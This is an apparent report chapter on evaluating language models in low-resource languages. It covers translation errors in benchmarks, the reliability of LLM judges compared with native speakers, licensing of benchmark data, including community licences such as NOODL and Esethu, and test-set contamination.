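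ScaLA, a grammar test, also contains errors, even though it starts from authentic Icelandic sentences. It deletes a word or swaps two neighbouring words in half of them to make them ungrammatical. Its makers checked only a sample of Danish sentences to see whether this worked. Some of the Icelandic sentences are still correct after losing a word, so a model that accepts them is marked wrong. Many of the sentences also come from parliamentary transcripts, and some are interrupted by the note "Speaker rings", which marks when the chair rang a bell.

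### How far to trust the Icelandic raters

Agreement between the raters ranged from 0.22 for HellaSwag to 0.74 for a small grammar test. Ingimundarson and colleagues judged these figures on a scale from a study of psychiatric diagnosis, on which most of them count as good or very good. By Krippendorff's stricter cutoffs, only three of the twelve sets support tentative conclusions, and none reaches the 0.80 needed for firm ones. The 0.74 comes from only 20 items, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.14 and 1.

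Low agreement doesn't weaken every result. The HellaSwag raters called no item valid and disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed. The MMLU sample of 28 items is too small to give a precise rate, but the benchmark would be bad even if 20% of all its items were valid. Middling figures, such as 55% for Miðeind's ARC, depend more on how strictly each rater judged the items.

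A bigger worry is that the raters' expectations may have affected their labels. They knew which sets a machine had translated, and they were writing a paper about flaws in benchmarks. Being "clearly" machine-translated was also one of the grounds for the worst label, so part of the gap between human and machine translations comes from the label's definition. The raters did leave out two sets that they had helped create, to avoid judging their own work. A blind test, with human and machine translations mixed together, would give a fairer estimate of the gap, though HellaSwag would probably still rate poorly.

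The public rankings are less affected by these errors than the table suggests. EuroEval labels HellaSwag, MMLU, MultiWikiQA and its version of ARC "unofficial" and apparently leaves their results off the leaderboard. But anyone can still use its software to test a model on them.

### Do the errors change the scores?

None of these audits tested models before and after the corrections. Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) did something similar for Latvian in *LAG-MMLU*. They translated 112 random MMLU questions with a free online service, then had a fluent speaker fix anything that could hinder understanding. Six models from 2024 answered both versions.

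| Model | Machine-translated Latvian | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.3% | 68.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Average | 71.3% | 74.3% |

The average gain of three points was not statistically significant, and the order of the six models did not change. Etori and colleagues conclude that machine translation may be good enough for comparing models in languages with established digital resources, like Latvian. The results support this conclusion for ranking models whose scores differ as much as these.

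Editing may still affect scores. A three-point difference is only three or four questions out of 112, and a test this small could easily miss a real difference of that size. Five of the six models scored higher on the edited version, so the machine's errors may have lowered their scores slightly. Both versions contain the same questions, so comparing each model's answers question by question would have been a more sensitive test.

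Etori and colleagues had no machine translation of the Giriama questions to compare, because translation systems kept mistaking the language for Swahili. One native speaker, with a degree in computer science and extensive experience as a translator, translated the questions. The models averaged 47.6% in Giriama and 83.6% in English. Nobody checked the translations formally, and Giriama may lack established words for terms such as "neurotransmitter", so some of that 36-point gap could come from the test itself, though it is hard to say how much without a second translator.

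Taguchi and colleagues found that changing the test set can reverse a ranking. They took a translation model that already covered Jinghpaw and trained it further on Jinghpaw folk tales and other narratives. For translation into English, its score on FLORES fell from 14.0 to 5.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, while its score on unseen narratives from the same collection rose from 2.3 to 13.0. The gain on narratives is not surprising, since the model had trained on similar stories, but versions with further training also did better on a third set, of textbook dialogues.

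A researcher who tested only on FLORES would have rejected the better model for everyday Jinghpaw. Errors in the Jinghpaw sentences may be part of the reason, but FLORES also covers news and travel instead of stories and conversation, and this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### When errors can be tolerated

Ingimundarson and colleagues ask whether a benchmark with 20% severely flawed items could still be acceptable if the rest clearly separates the models. A simple calculation gives part of the answer. Suppose a share b of the items is so broken that every model guesses among n answers, and a model gets a fraction a of the sound items right. Its expected score is

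s = (1 − b) × a + b/n

If 20% of the items in a four-choice benchmark are broken and models can only guess on them, a model that gets 90% of the valid items right scores 77%, and one that gets 80% right scores 69%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight and the guessing makes both scores noisier, so the builder needs roughly twice as many items to detect the difference. A perfect model would score only 85%. Random errors like these are tolerable for ranking models that are far apart.

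Benchmark errors are not tolerable when someone compares scores across languages. If the English version has no broken items and the Icelandic version has 20%, a model that is equally good in both languages will look worse in Icelandic. Errors are also not tolerable when someone makes an absolute claim, for instance that a model is accurate enough to use in a clinic.

Errors that favour particular models are more dangerous, because adding more items doesn't remove the bias. References copied from a translation engine favour that engine and others like it. A wrong answer key can even favour models that are worse at the language. A model that is good at Icelandic may reject *kalkúnn*, the bird, as the answer to a question about countries, while a weaker one that translates it as "turkey" may choose it and get the point. In the comparison of translations for Global MMLU, two leading models scored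 higher on machine-translated Yoruba than on professional translations, perhaps because errors or odd wording helped them too.

Whether a spelling mistake matters depends on what the benchmark measures. It rarely stops a model from answering a science question, and real users make spelling mistakes too. In a grammar test it can reverse the correct answer, and in a reference translation it lowers the score of any system that spells the word correctly.

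*SEATauBench* (2026) applies this distinction. The benchmark tests whether models can act as customer service agents in Southeast Asian languages, using software tools to handle airline, retail and telecom requests. Native speakers reviewed the translated tasks, and the process produced 2,894 approved corrections. The builders will include a correction in a future run only if it could change how a model performs the task, interprets company policy or uses a tool, or if it could change the final state of the customer's account or order. This is reasonable for a test that scores whether the customer got the right result, but it would be a bad rule for FLORES, where the program scores the wording.

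Even harmless errors can become harmful if developers train on the benchmark or tune their models to do well on it. Ingimundarson and colleagues think this is a particular risk for small languages, where a benchmark can make up a noticeable part of the available text. Duncan and colleagues worry that people could also copy and reuse the bad Māori sentences.

Builders can estimate their error rate by having a native speaker reread 100 random items, which takes a little over eight hours at five minutes an item. If the reader finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 3%. If the reader finds 20, it is probably between 13% and 29%. Builders should publish the marked items along with the rate because, as the Hausa results show, a percentage means little unless others can see what the reader counted as an error.

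## How are written answers graded, and can a language model do it?

Unreliable grading can make a benchmark's scores misleading even if all its questions are sound. Multiple choice mostly avoids this problem, because a program only has to compare the model's letter with the key. But we learn little from it about how well a model writes, since a model can choose heating over cold water in the palm-oil question without producing a word of Yoruba.

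When a model writes an answer, many answers may be right, and a correct one may still be clumsy, rude or in the wrong dialect. A program can count the words that the answer shares with a reference answer, native speakers can rate it, or another language model (an LLM judge) can grade it. The builders have to repeat the grading for every new model, whichever method they choose.

### Counting shared words

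The cheapest method, which researchers use with FLORES, is to have a program compare each answer with a reference written in advance. Exact match gives a point only for an identical answer. BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, developed for summarisation, count the words and short word sequences the two texts share.

These measures work badly in languages that pack a lot of grammar into each word. In Turkish, "in our house" can be *evimizde* or, more colloquially, *bizim evde*. The two share no whole word, so a model that writes one gets no credit if the reference uses the other. chrF, which counts shared strings of letters, gives some credit because both contain *ev* (house) and *de* (in). Languages without a standard spelling, such as Tunisian Arabic, cause a similar problem, because an answer can lose points on every word that the reference writer spelled differently.

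In *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in Cantonese, Japanese and Turkish, using both overlap measures and ratings from native or fluent speakers. They warned that ROUGE may underrate a fluent paraphrase, and relied more on the speakers' ratings in those cases. They considered human ratings crucial for Cantonese translation, where a sentence may have several equally good translations.

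*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz et al., 2026), a review of 33 papers that used LLM judges, recommends keeping overlap measures such as chrF alongside the judge to catch answers in the wrong language variety. For example, a fluent answer in Standard Arabic would probably share little text with a reference answer in Tunisian Arabic.

### Ratings by native speakers

People can recognise a good answer that nobody wrote down in advance, but collecting reliable ratings takes a lot of work. For the Meta project *MENLO* (2025), Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues collected 81,014 ratings of models' answers in 47 language varieties, most of them widely used. They recruited native speakers from each variety's region and used a test to screen out unreliable raters. At least three raters graded each answer from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, fit with local customs or local factual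 accuracy, following written guidelines for each grade. The raters agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84).

Human grading has to be repeated for every new model. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language company RWS, tests each model on 100 sentences in 29 languages, which produces 2,900 translations. If three people each spent a minute on every translation, grading one model would take 145 hours of work. Burkert and colleagues use LLM judges instead, adding that human raters come and go and their standards shift, so scores from different years might not be comparable.

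### IndQA

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a model grades written answers about Indian culture against criteria that people wrote. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages: Bengali, English, Gujarati, Hindi, Hinglish, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. OpenAI included Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, because so many people switch between the two in conversation. The ten subject areas include food, religion, everyday life, law, architecture and sport. Each language has about 190 questions on average, or about 19 per subject if they are evenly spread.

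OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, including a Telugu actor and screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who specialises in the temples of Odisha. The experts wrote difficult questions in their own languages, without translating from English. For each question, they supplied an English translation, an ideal answer and a rubric listing what a good answer should include or avoid. Other experts reviewed the material until they approved it.

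Each criterion in the rubric carries points according to its importance. A language model reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion, and the score is

score = points for the criteria met ÷ total points available

Suppose a question in Kannada asks why families in Karnataka share *ellu-bella*, a mixture of sesame and jaggery (unrefined sugar), at the Sankranti festival. A model answers that people exchange this winter food with neighbours and relatives, and that it stands for the bitter and sweet sides of life. The last part is wrong, because that is the meaning of the neem and jaggery people eat at the new year festival of Ugadi.

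| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the saying that goes with it: eat sesame and jaggery, and speak kindly | 5 | No |
| Does not confuse it with the Ugadi mixture | 4 | No |
| Says that people exchange it with neighbours and relatives | 3 | Yes |
| Names sesame and jaggery | 2 | Yes |
| Mentions that it is a winter food | 1 | Yes |

The answer earns 6 of 15 points, or 40%. Without weights, it would score 60% for meeting three of the five criteria, even though it misses the point of the custom. If the grader wrongly credited the saying, the weighted score would rise to 73%, so a grading mistake changes the score most on the most important criteria.

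Over many questions, such mistakes distort scores in a predictable way. Suppose an answer really deserves a share s of the points, and the grader wrongly credits a fraction f of the criteria it misses and overlooks a fraction m of those it meets. The reported score will be about

reported score = s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f

With f at 10% and m at 5%, a model that should score 35% scores 40%, and one that should score 55% scores 57%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17, but the order stays the same as long as the grader's error rates are the same for both models. OpenAI's announcement does not report how often its grader agrees with the experts.

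### Reading IndQA scores

OpenAI also selected the questions by difficulty. It ran each one on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some of the questions, GPT-5) and kept only those on which a majority failed to give an acceptable answer. Low scores were therefore partly a result of the design. According to the Indian education site Adda247, these were the scores at launch:

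| Model | IndQA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7% |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% |
| o3 (high reasoning) | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the scores illustrate what conclusions the design allows. OpenAI warns that the filter may put its own models at a disadvantage to other companies' models, for the same reason that *MultiNRC*'s filter may have hurt Gemini. We can therefore learn almost nothing from GPT-5's 0.6-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro about which was better at Indian culture.

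OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, because each language has its own questions. GPT-5 scored about 45% in Hindi and did worst in Bengali and Telugu, but the Bengali and Telugu experts may have written harder questions.

OpenAI recommends using IndQA to follow one family of models over time. That is better than comparing models from different companies, but the filter affects it too. OpenAI chose the questions partly because GPT-4o failed them, so a later model that played no part in the filtering would seem to have improved on GPT-4o more than it really had.

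GPT-5 scores 91 in Hindi on the multiple-choice index in Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language*, which is based on Global MMLU Lite. That is 46 points higher than its Hindi score on IndQA, so a score of 91 on translated exam questions is poor evidence that a model can explain a Hindi custom. The difference doesn't measure how much harder it is to write an answer than to choose one, because IndQA also has different subjects and left out most of the questions that the models could answer.

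### Bashkir speakers and LLM judges

To find out whether a language model can grade text in a low-resource language, researchers have to compare its ratings with those of people who speak the language. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) did this for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. They fine-tuned six small models on Bashkir text and had them generate passages. Three native speakers rated 100 passages from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correct use of the language. Three LLM judges rated 126 passages on the same scale.

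The table gives the average scores for grammar and language.

| Model that wrote the text | Grammar: judges | Grammar: speakers | Language: judges | Language: speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.75 | 1.81 | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
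| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.70 |

On grammar, the judges ranked the six models in almost the same order as the speakers, but the judges' scores were much closer together. On language, the judges ranked GPT-2 base first, while the speakers ranked it fifth. The judges scored it only 0.10 points above YandexGPT, a difference that Arabov and Khaybullina did not test and that could easily be chance. The more serious failure is that the judges gave these two models almost the same score, while the speakers scored them 1.5 points apart.

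Across all three criteria, the judges' averages ranged from 1.89 to 2.89 and the speakers' from 1.16 to 3.82. A narrower range doesn't matter if the order is right, so rank correlation is a fairer test. Rank correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put the passages in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Between judges and speakers, it was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for language, the last of which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The speakers agreed with one another reasonably well about language (alpha was 0.77), so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlation.

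The judges also compared passages in pairs. YandexGPT and Mistral lost none of their comparisons, and GPT-2 base and GPT-2 medium each won one out of 38. The comparisons therefore separated the strongest models from the weakest. However, Mistral won slightly more often than YandexGPT, which the speakers had clearly preferred on all three criteria.

This is a small study of weak models. The speakers rated only 9 to 23 passages per model, and about 73% of GPT-2 medium's output was not in Bashkir. The judges were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their training data was mostly Russian and English. A much larger judge might do better, but it would also have a different task, since the answers it graded would probably contain fewer and subtler mistakes.

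### Larger judges in other languages

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested four larger open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, as judges in 27 languages, most of them African. They had human ratings in African languages for one task, a set of 12,565 machine translations. The judges' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the judge and the wording of its instructions. The small Bashkir judges did about as well on grammar and coherence.

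They also had the judges grade reference answers written by people, which ought to get high marks in any language. When they translated the instructions from English into the language of the answer, one judge, Aya Expanse, lowered its average score for the Yoruba answers by 2.16 points on the five-point scale. Another, Gemma 3, raised its average by 0.76, partly because it had started from unusually low scores. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor wording may explain part of these changes. Some of the reference answers came from FLORES, and its errors might justify a low mark. But the judges graded the same answers under both sets of instructions, so a benchmark builder who rewords a prompt can change a language's score by more than the difference between most models.

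*MENLO* gives judges an easier task, because most of its languages have plenty of text online. Whitehouse and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, on pairs of answers that people had rated. When the models graded each answer separately, their grades implied the same preference as people's ratings (first answer better, second better or a tie) for only 37% to 45% of pairs. When they graded both answers together, agreement rose to between 50% and 59%. Choosing randomly among the three outcomes would give about 33%.

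Training on the speakers' ratings helped, and the best trained judge reached 63%. A smaller trained judge matched people 82% of the time in Turkish and 38% in the Bengali of Bangladesh. But each language had only about 38 pairs, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 35 points between the best and worst of 47 languages. Most of the 44-point difference here may therefore be chance.

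Judges' scores can also overstate progress. Whitehouse and colleagues used one trained judge to improve a small model's answers, then had people and a second trained judge grade the result in ten languages. The average gain was 0.36 points in the human grades and 0.86 in the second judge's grades, more than twice as large.

### When judges agree with people

LLM judges agreed best with people in *M-GATE*, whose 30 languages include Kinyarwanda, Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. A model translates an English sentence into one of these languages and then, in a separate request, translates the result back into English. Three judges compare the two English sentences and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning was kept. For most sentences, the judges also see a note on what must be kept, such as the hint of accusation in "I'm not saying he lied, but".

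Burkert and colleagues had three professional annotators rate 300 of these results. The annotators' average scores correlated at 0.78 with the average scores from the judges, which were small, cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The judges agreed with one another more closely than the annotators did (alpha of 0.82 against 0.69). Each judge favoured models from its own company only slightly, by an average of 0.025 points.

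The judges did well because they never had to read Kinyarwanda. The human raters were native English speakers who didn't read it either, so their agreement is evidence only about comparing the English sentences. A clumsy or ungrammatical Kinyarwanda translation can still be translated back into good English, and either translation step may cause a bad result. Round-trip scores are therefore a reasonable measure of whether meaning survives, but a poor measure of the quality of the Kinyarwanda.

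*M-GATE*'s other main task tests a skill that a judge of Kinyarwanda writing would need. Linguists wrote 100 sentences in each language, and models had to say whether each was grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of more than 50 models scored 0.36. The linguists had picked sentences that leading models found hard, so the score understates how well models spot ordinary mistakes. But most errors came from accepting ungrammatical sentences, and a judge with this weakness would be too generous to models that write badly, as the Bashkir judges were to GPT-2 base.

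A good rubric supplies the facts needed to grade an answer. Of the four qualities in *MENLO*, the judges did worst on local factual accuracy, which they had to assess from their own knowledge. In IndQA, an expert has already written down the facts, so the grader only has to find them in the answer. This should make its scores more reliable for knowledge of customs than for the quality of the writing, although the grader still has to understand the Odia or Telugu. Watts and colleagues also compared an LLM judge with their Karya workers, and found that agreement on individual answers dropped, particularly in Bengali and Odia, both IndQA languages. Agreement was also lower on answers with cultural nuances.

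### Checking a judge

Researchers often skip this comparison in the languages where they need it most. Of the 33 papers that Doğruöz and colleagues reviewed, 23 checked the judge against human or reference labels in at least one language. One of those 23 built a judge for dialogues in five languages and checked it only in English. Eight papers made no comparison, and three of those graded answers in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The review recommends that native speakers grade at least a small sample in each language.

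Such a sample can also be used to correct the scores. If speakers recheck some of the judge's decisions on a rubric, they can estimate f and m, and rearranging the earlier formula gives

corrected score = (reported score − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

Suppose the judge wrongly credits 30% of the criteria that answers miss and overlooks 10% of those they meet. A reported score of 50% then corresponds to a true score of (0.50 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.10), or about 33%. The speakers need to recheck answers from every model, because the judge may overrate one and underrate another. If the two error rates add up to nearly one, as they do when a judge is guessing, the formula divides by almost zero and its result is unreliable, so the speakers have to grade the answers themselves.

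## Who owns a benchmark, and what does its licence allow?

Anyone can recheck a benchmark if they have access to its questions, but they need permission to copy those questions in order to publish a corrected version. A licence gives that permission in advance, usually with conditions. But people can only license rights they hold, and a benchmark often contains the work of several people, so whoever releases it may not hold all the rights.

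### Four layers of rights

Everyone who helped make the Māori part of FLEURS, the speech benchmark whose mistakes Te Hiku Media listed, may hold rights in it. Volunteers wrote the English sentences for Wikipedia's sister sites, a translator put them into Māori, speakers read the Māori aloud, and researchers compiled the recordings into a dataset. Māori as a people may also claim a say over the dataset.

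Source text can cause legal trouble. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, trained translation models on JW300, a set of matching texts in different languages from a Jehovah's Witnesses website, and then ran into strict copyright barriers (Cashdan, 2025, *Pan-African Masakhane Initiative hindered by gatekeeping*). OPUS, a public library of translated texts, removed JW300 after a legal audit confirmed that the collection violated the website's terms of service (van Gassen, 2026, *Open but Incompatible*).

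Benchmark builders face the same risk. In the first version of *Global PIQA*, 28 of the 132 groups drew on sources such as recipe blogs, question forums and how-to books. Copying sentences from these sources may infringe copyright, but taking an idea from a recipe is generally fine, because copyright protects wording and not facts or methods.

A translator usually holds copyright in the translation, separate from any copyright in the original. The writer of a new question may also hold copyright in it, although a one-line question could be too short to qualify. Whoever selects and arranges the items may have rights in the collection as a whole. Creative Commons licences, the best-known open licences, cover only rights that the person granting the licence has the authority to license. So if a contributor copied questions from a textbook, an open licence on the benchmark does not give users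 the publisher's permission.

The community's claim is the hardest to fit into copyright law, which protects particular texts and recordings but gives nobody ownership of a language. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) affirms that these peoples have the right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures. The declaration has only "moral" force, as Ruckstuhl (2023) notes, but it has influenced how governments and companies handle consent and benefit-sharing.

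Even in New Zealand, where the community's claim has unusual official support, the law gives it little force. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, agreed in 1986 that the Māori language is a *taonga*, or treasure. As Mahelona points out, the tribunal's recommendations generally do not bind the government. Kukutai (2024) describes the lack of enforceable intellectual property rights as a continuing barrier for Indigenous peoples in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. Communities can state their conditions for using material in public collections by attaching Traditional Knowledge labels, but these labels have no legal force.

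Communities campaign for data sovereignty because of this gap between moral and legal claims. Data sovereignty is their authority over how others collect, store and use data from their language and culture.

### What Creative Commons licences permit

Creative Commons licences dominate the release of African language data, according to van Gassen. These are the main types:

| Licence | What users may do | Conditions |
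|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anything | None |
| CC BY (Attribution) | Copy, change and republish for any purpose | Credit the source |
| CC BY-SA (ShareAlike) | Copy, change and republish for any purpose | Credit the source and publish any adapted version under the same licence |
| CC BY-NC (NonCommercial) | Copy, change and republish, but not commercially | Credit the source |
| CC BY-ND (NoDerivs) | Copy and republish for any purpose, but only unchanged | Credit the source |

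FLORES and *Global PIQA* both use CC BY-SA 4.0. The FLORES builders had little choice, because two of the three sites they translated from use a ShareAlike licence and a translation is an adaptation. The licence allowed Abdulmumin and colleagues to publish their corrected translations into African languages without asking permission.

Licences can conflict when a benchmark combines several sources. Van Gassen checked more than twenty families of African language data and points out that nobody can publish CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC material together as one dataset, because ShareAlike requires the combined version to allow commercial use and NonCommercial forbids it. A NoDerivs clause is a problem even for a single source, because annotating a text changes it.

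A dataset's licence label can also be wrong. WAXAL, a collection of African speech data, is labelled CC BY 4.0, but its own page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face contradicts this. Tanzil, a source of Quranic text, is labelled CC BY, but its terms include a NoDerivs clause. Sometimes nobody can check the original terms. In the Congolese Radio Corpus, 402 of the 405 links to the source recordings no longer work.

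CC0 avoids these conflicts because owners give up all control over their data. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) describes a Kenyan project that collected 30,000 sentences in each of three languages (Kidawida, Kalenjin and Dholuo). Anyone can download its voice recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice site and build products with them without paying or crediting the speakers. The researchers encourage developers to build such products, but also want intellectual property specialists to be more involved so that the communities benefit.

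A dataset's creators may not have chosen its licence freely. Chijioke Okorie, one of the lawyers who designed NOODL, says funders of African datasets typically require CC0. In a workshop exercise, Okorie found that many language researchers used open licences without fully understanding them.

### Can Global PIQA forbid training?

In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Chang and colleagues release *Global PIQA* under CC BY-SA 4.0 but forbid anyone to train AI systems on it or on synthetic data seeded with its questions. These terms are hard to reconcile, because CC BY-SA lets people copy and adapt the material for any purpose, and training a model involves copying it.

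Under a Creative Commons licence, people who receive the material and pass it on may not add legal terms that stop others from doing what the licence permits. The organisers grant the licence, so they do not break this rule by adding a notice.

The bigger problem is that the ban appears in a footnote to the paper and is not part of the licence. Under CC BY-SA 4.0, any agreement not stated in the licence is separate from it, so a developer could accept the licence and ignore the footnote. To bind developers, the organisers would need their agreement, for example through a form that users must accept before downloading.

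The organisers could argue that the licence and the notice are a single offer, which allows every use except training. A court might accept this, since the footnote makes their intention clear. But if they wanted to forbid training, they should have written a different licence, because a developer could reasonably rely on the well-known meaning of the standard one they chose.

The ban becomes weaker as copies spread. Anyone may republish the questions under CC BY-SA, and its rule against added restrictions would prevent them from imposing the ban on the next user. The organisers cannot withdraw this permission, because the licence is irrevocable.

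Banning synthetic data is even harder. A developer could use the palm-oil question to generate fifty new questions about cooking oil without copying any of its wording. In countries where the law lets developers copy text for training without permission, a Creative Commons licence does not stop them from doing so.

The ban therefore probably legally binds very few people, although courts do not seem to have ruled on a notice like this one. It still has some use as a request, because developers who want to keep test questions out of their training data know to remove these. A company that trained on them anyway would find it hard to claim that it did so by accident.

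### Licences that communities wrote

Three licences try to give communities more control than Creative Commons does. The table summarises their terms.

| | Kaitiakitanga licence | Esethu licence | NOODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Te Hiku Media, for Māori data and tools | Lelapa AI, an African research lab, and partners, for isiXhosa speech | Chijioke Okorie, Melissa Omino and colleagues, for African datasets |
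| Who may use the data | People whose intentions fit Māori customs and values | Researchers freely; companies under a commercial agreement | Anyone, but users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit |
| What flows back | Any benefit goes to the source of the data and to Te Hiku Media's language work | Fees pay for new recordings | Money, computing access, collaboration or training, as the data provider decides |
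| Adoption | Te Hiku Media's tools and a New Zealand government lab | One isiXhosa dataset at launch | One Dholuo dataset as of April 2026 |

In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku Media describes its role as *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) of its recordings, not ownership. It does not openly release Māori data, and it handles requests for access according to Māori custom.

The licence comes in several versions. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the online service that lets other programs use its language tools. It also protects models derived from the data, which an ordinary data licence may not cover. According to Kukutai, users of the service must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text and speech. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* also forbids people to use Te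 Hiku Media's transcription tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Anyone who wanted to use that tool to transcribe recordings for a new Māori benchmark would need to ask permission first.

A signed agreement is much easier to enforce than a notice, but it binds only the people who sign it. Te Hiku Media also calls the licence "living" and expects to change it, which makes it harder for users to plan.

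Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* names the licence as the default for Māori cultural content from a government lab, with Te Hiku Media's permission. Taiuru has proposed five further Māori licences based on it. But nobody may use the licence's text without Te Hiku Media's approval, so others can't adopt it freely as they can a Creative Commons licence.

The Esethu licence combines a standard licence with a paid one. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) tried it out in *The Esethu Framework* on ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight readers. Researchers may use the recordings under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which combines the NonCommercial and ShareAlike conditions. Companies need a separate agreement and must pay, unless they are African. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest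 shareholding is African. The partners' contract requires them to spend all the proceeds on new datasets in isiXhosa or, if they agree, other African languages.

Rajab and colleagues project that these fees could expand the dataset from 10 to 893 hours in a year, which is hard to reproduce from the assumptions they give. They start with monthly revenue at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset, growing by 20% each quarter. Over a year, that adds up to about 16% of the original cost, enough for fewer than two more hours at the original price. To reach 893 hours, they must be assuming many more paying customers or much cheaper recordings.

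If builders used the Esethu licence for a benchmark, its NonCommercial condition might stop companies from freely testing products on the questions. A developer outside Africa might then have to pay to find out how well its model handles isiXhosa. Builders also couldn't publish a dataset that combined the material with CC BY-SA sentences from FLORES.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets different terms for users depending on where they are. Users in developing countries, meaning any country that the World Bank does not classify as high-income, get terms similar to CC BY-SA (Tarkowski, 2026, *NOODL*). Users in high-income countries must provide whatever benefit the data provider specifies before they use the data. NOODL has no general ban on commercial use.

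The first dataset to use NOODL was DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. Its creators chose the licence in workshops. However, Dholuo is also one of the three languages in the CC0 project, so a company that dislikes NOODL's terms can use those recordings for free instead.

China does not count as high-income, so Chinese AI companies owe nothing under NOODL. Tarkowski thinks American and Chinese companies should face the same terms. Lelapa AI raised a related objection while NOODL's creators were consulting on the licence, and the Esethu licence instead distinguishes between Africa and everywhere else. Tarkowski also warns that NOODL doesn't make clear how benefit-sharing will work or what a community can do if a company ignores it. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned Tarkowski's analysis and Mozilla's data projects supported NOODL's development,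 so the analysis's criticisms are more convincing than its praise.

Nobody seems to have tested any of the three licences in court, but they have influenced the wider debate. Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) describes a year of discussions with researchers about NOODL, Esethu and the effects of CC licences in Africa.

Marivate lists the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) alongside the three licences. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the principles in 2019 to guide people who handle Indigenous data. A benchmark builder can use them to decide what a licence should contain, and NOODL's benefit-sharing fits the principle of collective benefit well. But the principles neither grant permission nor create a legal duty, so a dataset that follows them still needs a licence.

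### How test questions leak into training data

*Global PIQA*'s organisers want to prevent contamination. Suppose a model remembers a share c of the questions from its training data and would get a fraction a of them right without having seen them. Its expected score is

s = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that would score 60% on 100 unseen questions will score about 68% if it has memorised the answers to 20 of them. That would put it ahead of a better model that scores 65% without having seen any.

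Contamination can happen without anyone cheating, because developers collect web pages in bulk and public benchmarks are on the web. Contamination can also cross languages. Aya's developers machine-translated the English PIQA questions into 93 languages and trained the model on them, so anyone who now translates PIQA to test Aya in one of those languages will be testing it partly on its own training material.

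The most direct defence is to keep some or all of the questions private. FLORES released only 2,009 of its 3,001 sentences. If the public and hidden sentences are equally difficult, a system that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them. But outsiders can't check the hidden sentences. If the hidden Hausa translations are as bad as those in the development split, a good system could lose points without anyone outside knowing why.

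Testing a model that runs only on a company's servers can also expose private questions, because the builder has to send the company every question. The company may promise not to train on them, but the builder has to trust it to keep that promise. Models that anyone can download don't have this problem, because the builder can run them on its own computers.

As a compromise, a builder can gate access to the benchmark. Hugging Face lets dataset owners record who asks for access and require each person to accept terms first. This would turn *Global PIQA*'s notice into an agreement. Gating works poorly with CC BY-SA, which lets anyone with access republish the questions without restricting access, so a builder who wants effective gating needs a stricter licence.

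Builders can also replace old questions with new ones. Exam boards write new questions anyway, so a benchmark like INCLUDE could add exam papers that schools set after a model's training ended. Replacing questions is much harder when native speakers write every one. *Global PIQA*'s organisers could have held back some of the unused Yoruba questions for later versions, but they published the whole pool. They had no spare questions in Ekpeye.

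### Open release or control

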